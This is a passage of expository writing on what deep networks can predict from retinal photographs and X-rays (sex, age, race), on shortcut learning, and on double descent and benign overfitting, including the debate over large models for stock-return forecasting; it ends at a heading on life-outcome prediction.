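Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that contribute most to a prediction. Eye doctors then examined 100 images without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure highlighted blood vessels. In the maps for body mass index and diastolic pressure, the highlighting was spread evenly or followed the round border of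 the picture.

The maps settle little, because they did not come from the network that made the accurate predictions. The team trained a smaller, less powerful network for each outcome and mapped that one. Bensmail's tumour models relied on different genes even when they were almost equally accurate, so a weaker network may not use the same parts of the eye as a stronger one. The maps also show only where the information is. The optic disc could matter because of its size, shape or colour, or because of the angles at which blood vessels leave it. Attention maps are least useful when a prediction depends on thousands of faint differences all over the retina, because an accurate map would then be evenly grey.

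### The search for what differs between men's and women's eyes

Ophthalmologists proposed many explanations for the result on sex, including the thickness of the optic nerve, the distance between the disc and the fovea (the point of sharpest vision), and traces of mascara. In 2020, Takehiro Yamashita's group in Japan used ridge regression to combine features that people can measure, such as how oval the disc is, the angles of the main blood vessels and the colours around the disc. Their model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779.

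Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, responded to that work by training their own network on UK Biobank photographs. The network identified sex correctly in 82.9% of cases, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91 if the scores are normally distributed. This was therefore a partial replication, and the team had fewer training photographs than Google.

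They then used the network to test one of the proposed explanations. In each cell of a woman's body, one of the two X chromosomes is switched off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that men lack. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they cannot have this patchwork. If the network depended on the patchwork, it should have classified them as men. But it classified 33 of their 36 photographs as female, so the team rejected the idea.

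To look for other explanations, they covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how much the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, around the fovea, did so in about half. This makes mascara an unlikely explanation. The team also drew boxes around the disc and fovea in 15,000 pictures, but the boxes' positions and sizes barely separated men from women. The angles between the blood vessels leaving the disc did differ between the sexes, as Yamashita's group had found.

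Dieck and colleagues also tested people on the vessel angles in an online quiz. After a tutorial and 50 practice photographs with feedback, 210 people classified 50 new ones. They averaged 54%, which is better than chance but far below the network. The best scored around 70%, but if all 210 people had a true accuracy of 54%, the top score on 50 photographs would be about that high by luck alone. The vessel angles therefore do differ between the sexes, but too weakly to explain the network's accuracy.

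Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, criticised the Japanese study for testing about 40 measurements on the same photographs without allowing for the false positives this produces. The objection is fair for claims about individual measurements, but less so for the combined AUC. In their own, stricter procedure, they trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, so that it could not use sex differences in disease, and generated altered photographs that the network scored as more male or more female. The "male" versions had thicker, more numerous vessels and a sharper optic disc. The team drew 14 hypotheses from these pictures, tested them all on 100 new photographs, and used another 400 to retest those that passed.

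Nine hypotheses passed the first test and five passed the second. In men, the network of blood vessels was longer and had more branches and junctions, vessels covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the disc was darker. These differences were much smaller in the second test. The gap in the number of branches, for example, fell from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27. In the first test, vessels also covered more of the lower outer quarter in men, by 0.51 standard deviations, but that difference disappeared in the second.

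In a session of about 15 minutes, the team taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Their task was to pick the man's eye from a pair. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% and the novices from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Part of the improvement over the earlier quiz came from the format, because choosing from a pair is easier than judging a single photograph. A score of 66% on pairs is equivalent to about 61% on single photographs. Scores on pairs can also be compared directly with an AUC. The trained people did about as well as the team's own network, which had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two groups of held-out photographs, but much worse than Google's.

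The accumulation formula gives a rough estimate of how much the five verified differences could contribute. They range from 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations, and together they would give an AUC of only 0.65 even if they were independent, which is unlikely for the three that measure the same vessels. Reaching 0.97 would take more than 100 independent differences of 0.25 standard deviations. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, an earlier version of the study, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) also concluded from the small effects that the network combines many subtle differences.

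The amount of data needed also suggests that the networks use many faint signs. A network could probably learn one clear sign from a few thousand photographs, but hundreds of faint ones would take far more. Networks that several members of Delavari's team had built earlier reached an AUC of 0.72 with 1,746 training photographs. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.93 with about 174,000, and Google reached 0.97 with nearly 1.8 million. The comparison is loose because the groups used different networks and test patients. Large networks also often need many examples even for simple tasks.

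Yamashita's group has continued to look for the missing features. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 measurements now predict sex with an AUC of 0.804 in people over 40, compared with 0.97 for Google's network. In the accumulation formula, where independent features add up in d², these AUCs correspond to d² values of about 1.5 and 7.1, so the measurements supply roughly a fifth of the network's signal. A lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, because 1,653 eyes are plenty for fitting 42 weights. The rest must come from features that nobody has measured or from combinations that a weighted sum cannot express. The group says that its measurements may not capture all the differences between the sexes.

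In one group of children, the accuracy of such measurements rose from 56.3% at an average age of 8.5 to 73.1% at 11.5, around the start of puberty. This suggests that hormones or growth contribute to the sex differences, and it is difficult to explain by differences in how clinics photograph boys and girls. Body size does not explain the sex differences, at least for the measured features. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) found that people with more "masculine" retinas were taller overall, but only because men are taller. The correlation with height was 0.01 among men alone and −0.04 among women. The index was weakly related to the length of the eyeball.

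Age predictions have also improved without a complete explanation. In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026) reduced the average error in UK Biobank to 2.85 years. The model's error was 3.35 years in a separate Dutch study, where it underestimated participants' ages by about two years on average, so part of what it had learned was specific to the British data. According to earlier work they review, information about age is spread across the vessels, the macula and the optic disc.

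### Race in X-rays

Retinal photographs are in colour and show pigment, so they might be expected to reveal a person's ethnicity. X-rays show neither colour nor skin, and radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from them. For *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, including the radiologist Judy Gichoya, trained standard networks on three large collections of chest X-rays from American hospitals. On held-out patients from the same collection, the networks identified those who described themselves as Black with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. On another hospital's patients, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98 for Black patients but fell further for Asian patients, to 0.89 in the worst cases. Networks also recognised race in CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, though usually less accurately.

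The team then tested possible explanations. For some, they trained a model on the suspected cue alone. For others, they removed the cue from the images or used only patients who lacked it.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses | Predict race from them alone | 0.61 or less |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from them alone | 0.61 |
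| Dense bone | Cap the brightness of the brightest pixels | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Visible disease | Test only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.93 to 0.94 |

They also looked for the part of the image that contained the information. An image's low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and its high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Networks trained only on the low frequencies stayed accurate until the images were obviously blurred, and those trained only on the high frequencies stayed accurate even when the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Images of 160 by 160 pixels were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and even a four-by-four grid of grey squares allowed predictions better than chance.

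Cropping gave similar results. The team divided each X-ray into nine squares and measured how well a network could tell white patients from the others. Blanking out any single square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, which is evidence that the networks weren't relying on the markers hospitals place in a corner of the image. Networks given only one square reached 0.87 or 0.88 in the top row, about 0.81 in the middle row and between 0.60 and 0.75 in the bottom row.

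Banerjee and colleagues were mainly worried about what this means for diagnosis. They took a network trained to detect disease, kept its filters fixed and retrained only the last layer to predict race. The retrained network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. A diagnostic network can therefore contain information about race that it was not trained to detect, and a radiologist checking its diagnoses could not tell whether it was using that information. The diagnoses could depend on race, but the experiment does not establish that they do.

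### Testing cues one at a time

The team concluded that no single cue they tested could explain the result, but conceded that many of those cues together might. The seriousness of this gap depends on how strong the cues are and how much they overlap.

If body mass index and the recorded diagnoses were independent, the accumulation formula would give them a combined AUC of about 0.62. The cues the team measured directly therefore cannot explain 0.97. But 45 independent cues as strong as the diagnoses could reach 0.97, as could about 220 as weak as body mass index. A chest X-ray could easily contain that many small differences in body shape, bone, posture, exposure and image processing. Each would fail a test of this kind, so a researcher who tested them all one by one could wrongly conclude that none mattered.

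A recorded measurement also leaves out much of what the image shows. Body mass index is a single number that doesn't record where on the chest the fat and muscle are, which an X-ray shows. Fourteen diagnostic labels leave out how severe each disease is and anything too mild to report. A low AUC from the recorded measurements therefore doesn't firmly limit how much a model could predict from the same traits as they appear in the image.

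Removing cues one at a time has the opposite weakness, because when several parts of an image contain overlapping information, the rest make up for whichever one is removed. Each of the nine squares of the X-ray looked unnecessary in this test, yet any one of the top three was nearly sufficient alone. A better test would remove or match many suspected cues at once, or train one model on all the measured cues and check how close its performance comes to the network's. Interactions between cues would still be hard to cover.

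Testing at other hospitals cannot settle the question either. Banerjee and colleagues argued that the networks probably did not rely on local habits of taking X-rays, because they also succeeded elsewhere. But many American hospitals share some habits. For example, staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine. If Black and white patients differ in how often they are X-rayed this way, the same cue will work in Boston, Atlanta and California.

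William Lotter later used two public collections of chest X-rays to show that the technical settings for taking and processing the images affected the networks' predictions of race (*Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays and Mitigating These Factors Reduces Underdiagnosis Bias*, 2024). This was partly because the settings differed between racial groups in the hospitals' data. Correcting for the settings, without using any information about race, also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease more often in some groups. Lotter did not claim that the settings explain everything, and the most plausible explanation at present is a mixture of anatomy and hospital practice in unknown proportions.

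### Knees, beer and refried beans

In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a small standard network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided eating refried beans or drinking beer. They deliberately chose habits that an X-ray could not sensibly reveal. On images from a large American study of arthritis, the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers traced the results to other information in the images, such as the patient's sex and race and the clinic that took the X-ray, all of which are related to what people eat and drink.

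These predictions are accurate for held-out patients from the same study, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a discovery about knees. They rely on the kind of shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues described, which can be surprisingly strong. On the Japanese island where Yamashita and colleagues did their latest study, 69.5% of the men smoked but only 15.1% of the women. A model that recognised only a person's sex would predict smoking there with an AUC of 0.78, higher than Google's network achieved for smoking in Britain.

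Comparing people within similar groups exposes this sort of shortcut. In the Japanese study, smokers had more "masculine" retinas than non-smokers, with average scores of 0.39 and 0.57 on a scale where 0 is most masculine. But the difference was not statistically significant among men alone (0.34 and 0.36) or women alone (0.65 and 0.64). The apparent effect of smoking was an effect of sex. Researchers can also match the groups before training, though only on characteristics that somebody has thought of and recorded. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026) describes a network that classifies the sex of people with diabetic eye disease. The 1,491 women and 1,476 men had similar ages, ethnic backgrounds, blood sugar and severity of disease, so the network could not use any of these to infer sex.

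Testing a network at another hospital can reveal whether it relies on cues specific to one place. Google's retinal network had not been strictly tested this way, because its held-out patients came from the same two sources as its training patients. Korot and colleagues trained a network on UK Biobank and tested it on patients at Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% overall, but it was 85.4% among patients with a healthy fovea and 69.4% among those with a diseased one. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from disease rather than the change of hospital, as one would expect if the network relies on real anatomy rather than a shortcut. The test was still fairly easy, since both sets of photographs were taken in Britain with cameras from the same manufacturer.

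Removing a suspected cue is more direct, and sometimes gives a clear answer. Dieck and colleagues processed their photographs to even out the colour differences between men's and women's retinas, and their network still reached 82.9%, so it did not need those differences. The knee study had less success, because a network prevented from learning one unwanted cue tended to learn another that it had previously ignored. This is expected when many weak signals overlap, and it means that a drop in accuracy after removing a cue is more informative than no drop.

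Researchers can use implausible targets such as beer as a baseline for other predictions from the same images. If a network can reach 0.73 for beer, then 0.73 for a disease does not show that the disease is visible in the knee. An AUC of 0.71 for smoking from a retinal photograph needs similar caution, because differences in age, sex and background might produce much of it. An AUC of 0.97 for sex is much harder to explain this way, because a hidden cue would have to separate men from women almost perfectly in both a British health study and American diabetes clinics.

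## From 2018: more parameters than examples

Google's retinal network had more than ten parameters for every photograph it trained on. Statisticians had taught for decades that such a model was likely to predict new cases poorly, because it could match its training data exactly, including chance patterns. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook: "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". On this view, a graph of error on new cases against model size should be U-shaped, with the lowest error at some moderate size.

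By 2018 many developers had stopped following this advice. They trained networks to match every training example, and the networks still predicted well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately mislabelled many of the training images. Networks that matched all the labels, including the wrong ones, still made respectable predictions for new images.

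### Error that falls twice

Belkin and colleagues wanted to see what happens between the two regimes, so they needed models whose size they could adjust freely. They used random features, which are fixed formulas containing randomly chosen numbers. In this case, each formula takes a random weighted sum of an image's pixels and passes it through a wave-shaped function. Training only fits the weights applied to the formulas' results, so a researcher can add as many parameters as needed by adding formulas.

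Belkin and colleagues trained these models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As the number of features grew, the error on held-out images first fell and then rose, as textbook theory predicted. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough for the model to fit every training image, where the model did no better than guessing. With more features the error fell again, eventually below that of any model with fewer than 10,000 features. The theoretical limit with infinitely many features had the lowest error of all. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks, random forests and boosting.

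Many famous networks were probably never in the second descent. To match its training data exactly, a model needs roughly one parameter for each value it has to reproduce. ImageNet has about a million images in a thousand classes, so matching it exactly would take around a billion parameters, and many of the networks trained on it had fewer. For those networks, Belkin and colleagues consider the old U-shaped curve the better guide.

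The peak was not entirely new either. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points to related results from as early as 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that most statisticians missed it because they worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularisation, which flattens the peak.

### How training picks one exact fit

Most of the exact fits open to such a large model predict badly, so what matters is which one training finds.

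If the training data contains one patient, with feature values 1 and 2 and an outcome of 5, then the weights (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all give exactly 5. Their sums of squares are 25, 6.25 and 5, and 5 is the smallest sum possible for an exact fit.

Ordinary training finds this smallest fit without being instructed to. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Training starts with all weights at zero, and each step adds some multiple of the training patients' feature values. In the example, every step therefore keeps the second weight at twice the first, and (1, 2) is the only exact fit with that property. As its penalty shrinks towards zero, ridge regression approaches the same weights, which is why statisticians call the result "ridgeless".

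The peak occurs when there are exactly as many features as examples, because there is then normally only one exact fit to choose. That fit often needs enormous weights to reproduce chance quirks in the examples using features that have little to do with them. Extra features allow smaller weights. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves through ten points, the overall size of the weights was about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

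Small weights also make memorising random errors less harmful. Suppose a training patient's outcome is too high by 1 for no reason recorded in the features, and each of the p features is either +1 or −1. The exact fit with the smallest weights accounts for this error by changing every weight by 1/p. For a new patient, whose features have unrelated signs, these changes mostly cancel, so the prediction typically moves by only 1/√p, or 0.01 with 10,000 features.

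A large model can lose the signal in the same way as the noise. If only one of the 10,000 features matters and its true weight is 1, the smallest fit to this one patient gives it a weight of 0.0001 and spreads the rest over the irrelevant features.

### The error in the simplest case

Hastie and colleagues worked out how these effects balance. In their simplest case, the features are independent and equally variable, and the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Let γ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, r² the variance of the signal and σ² the variance of the noise. For large datasets, the error beyond the noise that no model can remove is

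σ²γ / (1 − γ) when γ is below 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) when γ is above 1

When γ is below 1, the only extra error comes from noise that gets into the weights, and this error becomes infinite as γ approaches 1. When γ is above 1, the error from noise shrinks as features are added, but error from lost signal appears and grows, because the fit captures only a fraction 1/γ of the signal.

The middle column of the table gives the results for a signal five times as strong as the noise (r² = 5, σ² = 1). A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 5.

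| Parameters per example | Error if the model has every relevant feature | Error if it has only some of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 4.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 6.44 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 28.09 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 28.38 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 4.94 |
| 3.5 | 3.97 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.64 |
| 100 | 4.96 | 4.96 |

The second fall in the middle column's error is no reason to use a large model. The error falls only to 3.47, at about 1.8 parameters per example, while a model with a tenth as many parameters as examples has an error of 0.11. With 100 parameters per example, the model does barely better than predicting zero. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, a model with more parameters than examples always does worse than predicting zero.

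This comparison favours small models because each row of the middle column is a separate problem in which the model's features contain the whole signal, even when there are few of them. In practice, a small model usually leaves something out. In the right-hand column, the problem stays fixed and the model uses more of the available features in each row. The features left out are assumed to hold 5/(1 + γ)^1.5 of the signal, which acts as extra noise. The best large model, at 4.33, now beats the best small one, at 4.93. Neither predicts well, and using too many features still makes the predictions worse.

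A well-chosen ridge penalty does better than the exact fit at every ratio in both columns. In cases like the one on the right, Hastie and colleagues found that a model with such a penalty does best with around one parameter per example, where the unpenalised model is useless. So the peak comes largely from fitting without a penalty, and developers who tune their regularisation may never see it.

### What makes large models win

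A very large model is the best choice only if its features are related in a helpful way. Hastie and colleagues show this with features that are all noisy measurements of a few latent factors. Each new feature measures the same factors again, so the error keeps falling no matter how many are added, and the best penalty shrinks to zero.

Bartlett and colleagues gave a more general condition, and called a perfect fit to noisy data that still predicts almost as well as possible "benign overfitting". They describe the data by directions, which are weighted combinations of features. Patients differ a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If the variances, from largest to smallest, are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the first k directions are the important ones, the number of remaining directions that effectively matter is

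R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If all the remaining directions have the same variance, R is simply how many there are. With n examples, the error that comes from fitting the noise is then roughly proportional to

σ²(k/n + n/R)

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training patients, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, each with a ten-thousandth of the variance of a strong one. Fitting the noise exactly increases the error on new patients by about 1% + 1% = 2% of the noise variance, apart from a constant that the theory does not specify. The model can use the weak directions to fit the noise because every training patient has a distinctive pattern in them. New patients hardly vary along these directions, so the noise fitted there has little effect on their predictions.

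The weak directions must greatly outnumber the examples, and the sum of their variances must be small compared with the number of examples, or the fit will lose the signal too. In a space with infinitely many dimensions, both conditions hold only if the variances shrink at almost exactly the right rate. They are much easier to meet with a large but finite number of features that each contain a little independent noise. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) argues that nobody should expect benign overfitting in general, even in linear regression. If the true relationship is not a weighted sum of the features, the smallest exact fit will generally predict less accurately than the best weighted sum, however much data there is.

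It also matters which features carry the signal. d'Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues (2021), in *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems*, studied data in which a tenth of the features are "strong", with ten times the variance of the rest. "Strong" and "weak" refer only to how much a feature varies, so a weak feature may predict the outcome very well. When the answer depended mainly on the strong features, a random-feature model's error fell sooner as the model grew and settled at a lower level. The task was generally harder when the answer depended mainly on the weak ones. Training with the logistic loss, a measure of error that developers commonly use for yes-or-no questions, eliminated the peak on data without noise and made it much smaller on noisy data.

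A large model can overfit harmlessly because it stores the noise in its training data in directions along which the data hardly vary. If a weak signal about an outcome lies in those same directions, the fit with the smallest weights treats it much like noise, which makes it harder to explain surprising predictions by capacity. Real networks may escape this problem because they learn their own features and can amplify a weak pattern in early layers. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers networks only when training barely changes the weights from their random starting values, and that learning the features could change the results significantly.

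Regularisation can also make a model rely more on shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed data in which each example has a part that determines the answer, such as the shape of a digit, and a part that merely tends to accompany it, such as the digit's colour. Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, linear regression on average does not rely on the colour. Adding a ridge penalty makes it rely on the colour, and the penalty that gives the lowest error on held-out data lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases this reliance. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that a large random-feature model behaves like linear regression with an additional penalty, so the same trade-off applies to it.

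Finally, large models help only when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. In *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) derived the exact error for models whose features are waves of different frequencies. With 1,000 possible waves, 800 observations and no noise, a model that uses all 1,000 waves has an error equal to 20% of the signal. The best model with fewer than 800 waves uses 400 and has an error of 80%. If the noise is half as strong as the signal, the errors are 60% and 99%. Once the noise is stronger than the signal, their formula implies that the best model uses no waves at all.

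### What counts as a large model

Part of the puzzle comes from measuring a model's size by its parameter count. In Belkin and colleagues' graph for random forests, the horizontal axis first counts the leaves of a single decision tree, until the tree fits the training data exactly, and then counts how many such trees the forest averages. Adding leaves makes a tree more flexible, but averaging more trees makes the predictions smoother. The error starts falling again once the axis has switched from leaves to trees. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) made this objection for several traditional methods and argued that their error curves return to the familiar U shape when plotted against the number of parameters a model effectively uses.

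One way to count a model's effective parameters is to measure how strongly its fitted values respond to the outcomes in its training data. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. A regression with 15 features and no penalty has 16 effective parameters, including its constant. A regression with 1,000 features and an enormous penalty has only one, because it predicts nearly the same value for every case.

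Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that some of these measures are nearly circular. The versions designed for new data peak where the number of features equals the number of examples, as test error does, but their definitions nearly restate test error. The paper's alternative compares the lists of feature values that a model computes for pairs of inputs. Complexity is one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is zero if every input produces the same list, because the features then don't distinguish between inputs, and one if all the lists are at right angles to each other.

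For d independent features of equal variance, this measure of complexity equals 1 − 1/d. Going from one feature to ten raises it from 0 to 0.9, but going from 1,000 to 10,000, which adds 9,000 parameters, raises it by only 0.0009. Allerbo and Schön also separate the complexity of a model from that of the function it ends up with, since a complex model can always produce a simple function. This removes much of the paradox, because beyond the peak the range of possible functions keeps growing while the function that training selects gets smoother. But the error on new cases still falls, rises to the peak and falls again as parameters are added, so a developer choosing the size of an unpenalised model has to allow for the peak however complexity is defined.

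### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

Stock returns are a hard test for these ideas, because even the best models explain only 1% or 2% of the monthly variation in the market's return. In 2024 Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou published *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, which reported that forecasts of the American stock market keep improving as the number of parameters grows far beyond the number of examples.

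They started with 15 predictors: 14 standard ones, such as dividend yields, interest rates and inflation, and the market's own latest return. They then multiplied these by random weights, added them up and took the sine and cosine of the result. Repeating this 6,000 times gave 12,000 random features. These contain no information beyond the original 15 predictors, but they let a linear model fit very complicated curves. In the most extreme version, ridge regression fitted 12,000 parameters to only the latest 12 months of returns, or 1,000 parameters per example. A simulated investor then put money into the market in proportion to its forecast return for the next month.

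Many of the objections concern the lack of a constant term in Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's regression, which meant it could not simply predict the average return. Guo and colleagues report that Buncic's *Simplified: A Closer Look at the Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) found that the advantage of large models disappears when a constant is included and the forecasts from different random draws are combined differently. Kelly and Malamud defended the omission in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025), arguing that the average monthly return, 0.007, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these average 0.16, which is clearly different from zero.

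Guo and colleagues also explain how the model could work without a constant. Most of the predictors change slowly, so many of the random features are almost fixed over 12 months, and together they can replace the constant. When the team subtracted each feature's average, which prevents this, the Sharpe ratio of Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's preferred version fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

The large model works again when a constant is included, but it does little more than predict the average of the last 12 months. The table gives Guo and colleagues' Sharpe ratios for each strategy.

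| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Invest in proportion to the last 12 months' average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's preferred penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen from past data only | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

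The small advantages over the 12-month average are not statistically significant. In almost half of the months, the procedure that chose the penalty from past data picked the largest one available, which removes practically all of the features' influence. Guo and colleagues also gave the model predictors from randomly chosen other periods, which cannot contain information about the month being predicted. The version with the real predictors had a lower Sharpe ratio than about two thirds of the versions with random ones.

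Hastie and colleagues' formula shows how a large model could look good even if its features carry no signal. In that case r² is zero and only the noise term σ²/(γ − 1) remains. This term is ten times the noise variance with 1.1 parameters per example, but about a thousandth of it with 1,000. The error therefore falls steadily as the model grows, although the model is learning nothing and its forecasts are only returning to the average. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. The error of the unpenalised model peaked at one feature per month of data and then fell, but it stayed above that of the plain average throughout.

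Other critics reached similar conclusions in different ways. According to Nagel's *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), the 12-month model is close to a simple rule based on a weighted sum of the last 12 returns, with weights from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, and with smaller bets when the predictors have been volatile. Kelly and Malamud answered that this rule is not a fair benchmark, because Nagel derived it from their model after the fact. Guo and colleagues avoid this objection by using the historical average as their benchmark, as economists have done for decades.

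Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, summarise two further criticisms. Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025), in *The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World*, argue that adding predictors can also add noise, and that the original analysis underestimated this noise. Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, points out that rescaling the random features within each training window breaks a condition that the theory of these features requires. Coqueret and Laguerre also tested how stable the results are. The strategy's average monthly return was about 4% over the full sample, but 7% from 2005 to 2019 and only 0.5% from 1975 to 1989. They suspect that the relationship between the predictors and returns changes over time, a problem that more capacity can't fix.

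The critics have the stronger argument about the 12-month model, because its forecasts are too close to a moving average to be evidence that complexity helps. The predictors may still be useful, since 12 examples would be too few to learn any subtle relationship. Guo and colleagues accept that machine learning designed around the way markets change might still find one. The criticism also doesn't cast doubt on the earlier result that ridge regression can profit from weak signals, because that result came from thousands of individual shares every month.

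### How much predictability a poor fit can hide

Kelly and Malamud have since shifted their argument from how well models predict to how well they could predict. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) uses a model's prediction errors to derive a minimum for how predictable something really is.

Suppose that each outcome is a predictable part plus noise with variance σ². A ridge forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, and those outcomes contain noise, so the forecast does too. On average, the variance of this inherited noise is σ² times L, where L is the sum of the squared weights on past outcomes, averaged over the test months. The weights depend only on the predictors and the penalty, so a researcher can calculate L without knowing anything about the true relationship. The forecast error must therefore be at least σ²(1 + L). Turning this around gives a minimum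 for the share of variation that somebody who knew the true relationship could explain:

true share ≥ (measured share + L) / (1 + L)

For example, let L be 0.25. If the outcomes were pure noise, the model's measured share would be −25%, which is worse than predicting zero. If its measured share is 0% instead, the model must have picked up enough signal to make up the difference, so the true share is at least 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

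Chen and colleagues applied this to the same standard predictors, using up to 20,000 random features. They trained on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested on data from 1990 to 2024. They calculated the minimum with two kinds of random feature: tanh, which flattens extreme values, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They first removed the part of each series that its own previous value could predict. The last column shows the best result from the other models they tried.

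| Quantity | Minimum, tanh | Minimum, ReLU | Best share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Dividends relative to prices | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Long-term bond yield | 27% | 15% | 1% |
| Long-term minus short-term interest rate | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The method seems to detect some predictability, since the tanh minimum had a correlation of 0.80 across all 14 series with the best share that any of the models explained. For market returns, however, the gap between 19% and 2% is very large. By the paper's formulas, if the true share were 20%, an investor who knew the relationship would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, more than three times that of holding the market. Chen and colleagues believe the relationship exists but is too complicated to learn from the available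 data.

The figure is open to doubt. The proof assumes that the noise has constant variance and is independent of the predictors in every month. Chen and colleagues rescale the data to even out the variance, and their simulations suggest that this works. Independence is harder to defend for market returns because the latest return is one of the predictors. This month's noise therefore affects next month's predictors, both through the return and through every ratio that contains a share price. The simulations generate the noise separately from the predictors, so they do not test the independence assumption. The table also reports the highest minimum over many model sizes, which makes a high figure more likely by chance than the stated 95% confidence implies.

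Even if the calculated minimum is right, it does not support the original claim. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the share that the lightly penalised model explained fell quickly as they added features, while the calculated minimum usually rose or stayed level. Larger models were therefore more useful for estimating how much signal there was, but they predicted less well.

### Capacity without signal

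Hastie and colleagues recall an experiment from 2016 in which standard image networks matched their training data even after researchers replaced all the labels with random ones. These networks had as much capacity as the ones that recognise images well, but they could not predict anything, because the labels had no relation to the images. Capacity therefore explains why 22 million parameters need not ruin a prediction of sex from a retinal photograph, and why a large model can use patterns that a small one has to leave out, but it doesn't explain why men's and women's retinas would differ. The conditions that most favour large models, such as thousands of features that all reflect the same few causes, are properties of the data.

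## From 2020: hidden common causes in health records and life histories

When 160 teams tried to predict people's life outcomes from a long survey of family life, using thousands of answers improved little on predictions from four well-chosen facts. This was despite the expectation that answers about a family's money, health, housing and relationships should reflect a few underlying circumstances, such as poverty or a parent's depression. Models trained on medical records have had more success. One proposed explanation is that the latent factors behind many diseases also leave traces throughout a patient's record.

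### The Fragile Families Challenge

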